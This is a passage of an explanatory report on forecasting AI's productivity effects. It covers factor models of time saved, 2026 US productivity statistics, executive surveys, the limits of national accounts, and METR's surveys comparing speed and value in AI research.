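| Hours in which people use AI | 25% | 1.6% | 60% | 3.8% |
| Gross time saving | 15% | 1.3% | 60% | 5.0% |
| Share left after checking | 50% | 1.8% | 95% | 3.4% |
| Share that goes into work | 25% | 1.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
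| Relative value of that work | 25% | 1.1% | 150% | 6.3% |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. The value of the extra work matters most because it is the least certain factor. If each range covers nine-tenths of the possibilities on a logarithmic scale, and the factors are independent, the gain in output lies between roughly 0.6% and 10%. The value of the extra work accounts for 39% of that uncertainty, while the gross saving and the share that goes into work account for 23% each. The share of hours in which people use AI accounts for only 9%, although the OECD's scenarios mainly vary adoption.

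Some factors can exceed 100%. If 95% of the saving is left after checking, all of it goes into work, and that work is worth one and a half times the average, the gain is 17%, more than the gross saving of 12%. The share that goes into work can also exceed 100% if AI leads people to work longer days. If that share is 120% and the other factors keep their original values, output rises by 6.0% but hours rise by 1.7%, so output per hour rises by only 4.3%. The share left after checking can also be negative, as in METR's early-2025 trial. In that case, using AI takes more time than it saves, and the gain becomes a loss.

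A forecaster can also apply the same correction twice. Randomised trials that time whole tasks already include most of the time spent checking, so taking off another 30% for checking would count it again. If a forecaster gives extra reports a low value because they have to wait for a committee, a separate deduction for bottlenecks may count the same delay again. In Anthropic's January 2026 revision, multiplying the separate reductions for failed tasks and for complementary tasks would have given 0.6 points a year, whereas applying both within one model gave 0.8.

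The factors also affect one another. A worker who skips the checking keeps more of the gross saving, but the errors that get through make the work less valuable. Forecasters who can measure the value of a team's total output directly should use that instead of multiplying five uncertain numbers. They should use the five factors only to find out where a gain was lost.

### American productivity in late 2026

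American labour productivity outside farming and government grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. That is a real improvement on the 2010s, but it is close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

Total factor productivity rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The total factor productivity figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and is adjusted to remove the effect of working people and machines harder.

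One optimistic explanation is that better tools raise workers' output per hour before the economy as a whole becomes more efficient. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) reports that San Francisco Fed researchers compare the present with the 1990s, when labour productivity also accelerated ahead of total factor productivity and the full benefits of the internet took several more years to appear. The researchers suggest that a similar boom may be under way now, but would become clear only in retrospect.

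Luck instead attributes the pickup to firms that kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have hired few people since. The industries that kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted that slowdown or which industries' productivity accelerated. The industry productivity figures end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so this is good evidence about how the pickup began but weak evidence about 2026.

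Investment figures also count against the idea that most workers have much better equipment. Luck finds that growth in the capital stock has slowed. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. However, a firm's AI subscription may not count as investment, so its workers could have better tools that these figures leave out.

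The latest data fit Luck's account fairly well. Over the year to the third quarter, output grew by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.2%. In the boom of the late 1990s, output grew by about 5% a year. But in the third quarter alone, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours. A few more quarters like that would be hard to explain by slow hiring after the pandemic.

### How firms use AI and what they gain

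*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing rapidly. The staff judge that the effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and call adoption "widespread but shallow". They found that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. Bove describes similar results from an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives in March. The researchers attributed the gap to output that had yet to arrive. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if executives had overestimated their gains.

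Baslandze and colleagues also find that the gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. A forecast that starts from time saved could miss such gains, because a new product that customers like may not save anyone time.

Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, roughly divided firms into three groups in a July interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some are less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI but don't yet produce more. Most have not begun to use it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a great deal. Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point of growth in total since 2019, and expected labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD,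 told the same outlet that total factor productivity (TFP) had not driven productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026.

By November, Furman saw signs that AI was raising productivity, but described them as "debatable and not large". *The AI Boom's Two Engines* leaves out any such gains when it estimates that data centre construction has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Furman put the extra investment into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. That investment had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but about three-quarters of the equipment and construction came from abroad, and imports do not add to American GDP.

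### Why national data cannot isolate AI's effect

GDP rises when a firm builds a data centre, whether or not anyone saves time with the computers inside it. A forecaster who saw GDP come in 0.6% higher than expected could therefore mistake spending on AI for a benefit of using it. Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the national accounts do not help to separate the two, because they have no line item for AI. They estimate AI's effect indirectly from industry accounts and, in their baseline model, find evidence that it raises productivity. Luck compares industries and finds no such pattern, so whether AI appears to raise productivity seems to depend on the method.

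Other causes of productivity growth have coincided with AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity* notes that productivity began to accelerate when AI investment was still small, and when more people than usual were changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. It adds that AI could be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* mentions uneven adoption and the need for complementary investment as reasons gains on individual tasks may not show up in national figures.

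The figures are also too noisy to reveal a small effect. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated productivity growth for the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, and BLS then revised it to 2.4%. The revision is three times the annual contribution that CBO expects from AI. For nonfinancial corporations, the revised release puts growth over the same year at 5.0%. Longer averages also change. Anthropic's November 2025 forecast used a growth rate of 1.8% since 2019, which BLS now puts at 2.3%. One more year of growth at 2.4% could have raised the average by only about a tenth of a point, so revisions or a different measure must explain most of the change.

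Suppose that productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to AI, and that economists know what average growth would have been without AI. The average over $n$ years then has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. For an effect of $g$ points a year to be twice the standard error, the data must cover

$$n = \left(\frac{3}{g}\right)^2$$

years. An effect of 1.8 points would take about three years to detect, an effect of half a point 36 years, and CBO's tenth of a point 900 years. In reality nobody knows the growth rate without AI, which makes the task harder. National statistics could therefore expose a very large forecast as wrong fairly soon after AI was supposed to take effect, but they can't distinguish a small gain from none. Syverson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, reaches a compatible verdict in a paper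 for EIG (2026): case studies show convincing gains in particular businesses, but it is too early to be certain of any effect on the whole economy.

### Borrowing from transport appraisal

British road planners forecast a road scheme's benefits, then check the results, typically one and five years after it opens. The results were disappointing for most of the English schemes with recent five-year evaluations. But because the evaluations compare traffic, speeds and accidents with a written forecast, planners can learn which assumption failed.

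An insurer could do the same with AI. Before giving its analysts a new system, it would record how many claims they settle per paid hour, how many of those claims it later has to reopen, and how long customers wait. It would write down what it expects each figure to be in two years, and introduce the system in some offices later than in others so it can compare them. Claims settled are a better measure than reports drafted, because a claim settled correctly has passed through every slow stage. The surveys of executives could also support a similar test. If the missing gains are only delayed, the same firms' revenue should catch up with what the executives reported in 2026.

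A Federal Reserve note (2026) proposes watching whether AI's effects across the economy stay concentrated in investment or begin to appear in the labour market and aggregate productivity. It finds limited signs so far that AI has broadly transformed output or jobs, although financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI.

Forecasters should publish ranges that reflect the uncertainty in every step from time saved to output. A range that varies only adoption will be too narrow if the value of the extra work is more uncertain, as it is in the illustration. False precision can lead to large budget errors. Luck cites CBO's estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that if the recent acceleration in productivity proved temporary, the error could add $2.2 trillion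 to federal borrowing. A finance ministry that plans to spend the gains from AI needs to know the low end of the range at least as much as the middle.

Any forecast should explicitly state what it assumes workers do with the time they save. For example, a forecaster could write, "Of each hour saved, workers spend 30 minutes on other paid work worth 60% of their average output, and rest for the other 30 minutes during paid hours." Readers who have seen surveys of how workers use their time can then dispute a particular number, and a later evaluation can test it. Most forecasts already make such an assumption but leave it implicit in the model.

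### Value, speed and the pace of AI research

Surveys could give forecasts better inputs by asking how much more valuable a person's work has become with AI, instead of how much faster it is. METR recommends this in the report on its 2026 survey of technical workers, and defines value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Answers about value can account for tasks that people do only because AI made them quick, and for valuable work that was impossible before. METR acknowledges that the question is more opaque and harder to answer.

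METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about other people's work, because they may give less biased answers than the workers. That is plausible but unproven. In the survey by the consulting firm Section, executives claimed much larger time savings than their staff did, though the executives were describing their own work.

Another approach is to find out what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to avoid losing access for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer receives most of the benefit when an employee works faster. Transport researchers had the same difficulty when they asked business travellers what a faster train was worth. METR proposes asking employers, and taking away some people's access so that the answers have consequences.

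The choice between asking about speed and asking about value is especially important for forecasts of how fast AI will speed up AI research. METR's respondents reported being three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In the model that Tadepalli uses, research progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.55. With the speed figure, progress in the model is 1.8 times as fast, so three years produce about 5.5 years of progress at the old pace. With the value figures, three years produce 3.6 to 4.4 years of progress.

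An error of that size would stay roughly the same from year to year in a forecast for insurance, but it can grow in a forecast for AI research, because better models are expected to speed up building the next ones. A forecaster who overestimates this year's progress will start next year's forecast by assuming AI that is too capable. A laboratory that judges its progress by speed could also conclude that it had passed a threshold for dramatic acceleration when the value of its research had risen much less. If it underestimates the acceleration instead, it may have less time than it thinks to prepare safeguards. It should therefore plan for the whole range of estimates rather than pick the most convenient one.

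METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would show how well they predict their own gains. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Asking again in March 2027 would only compare that prediction with another self-estimate. To test it against measured working time, METR could time how long teams with successive models take to reach the same research result, as it did in its November pilot.
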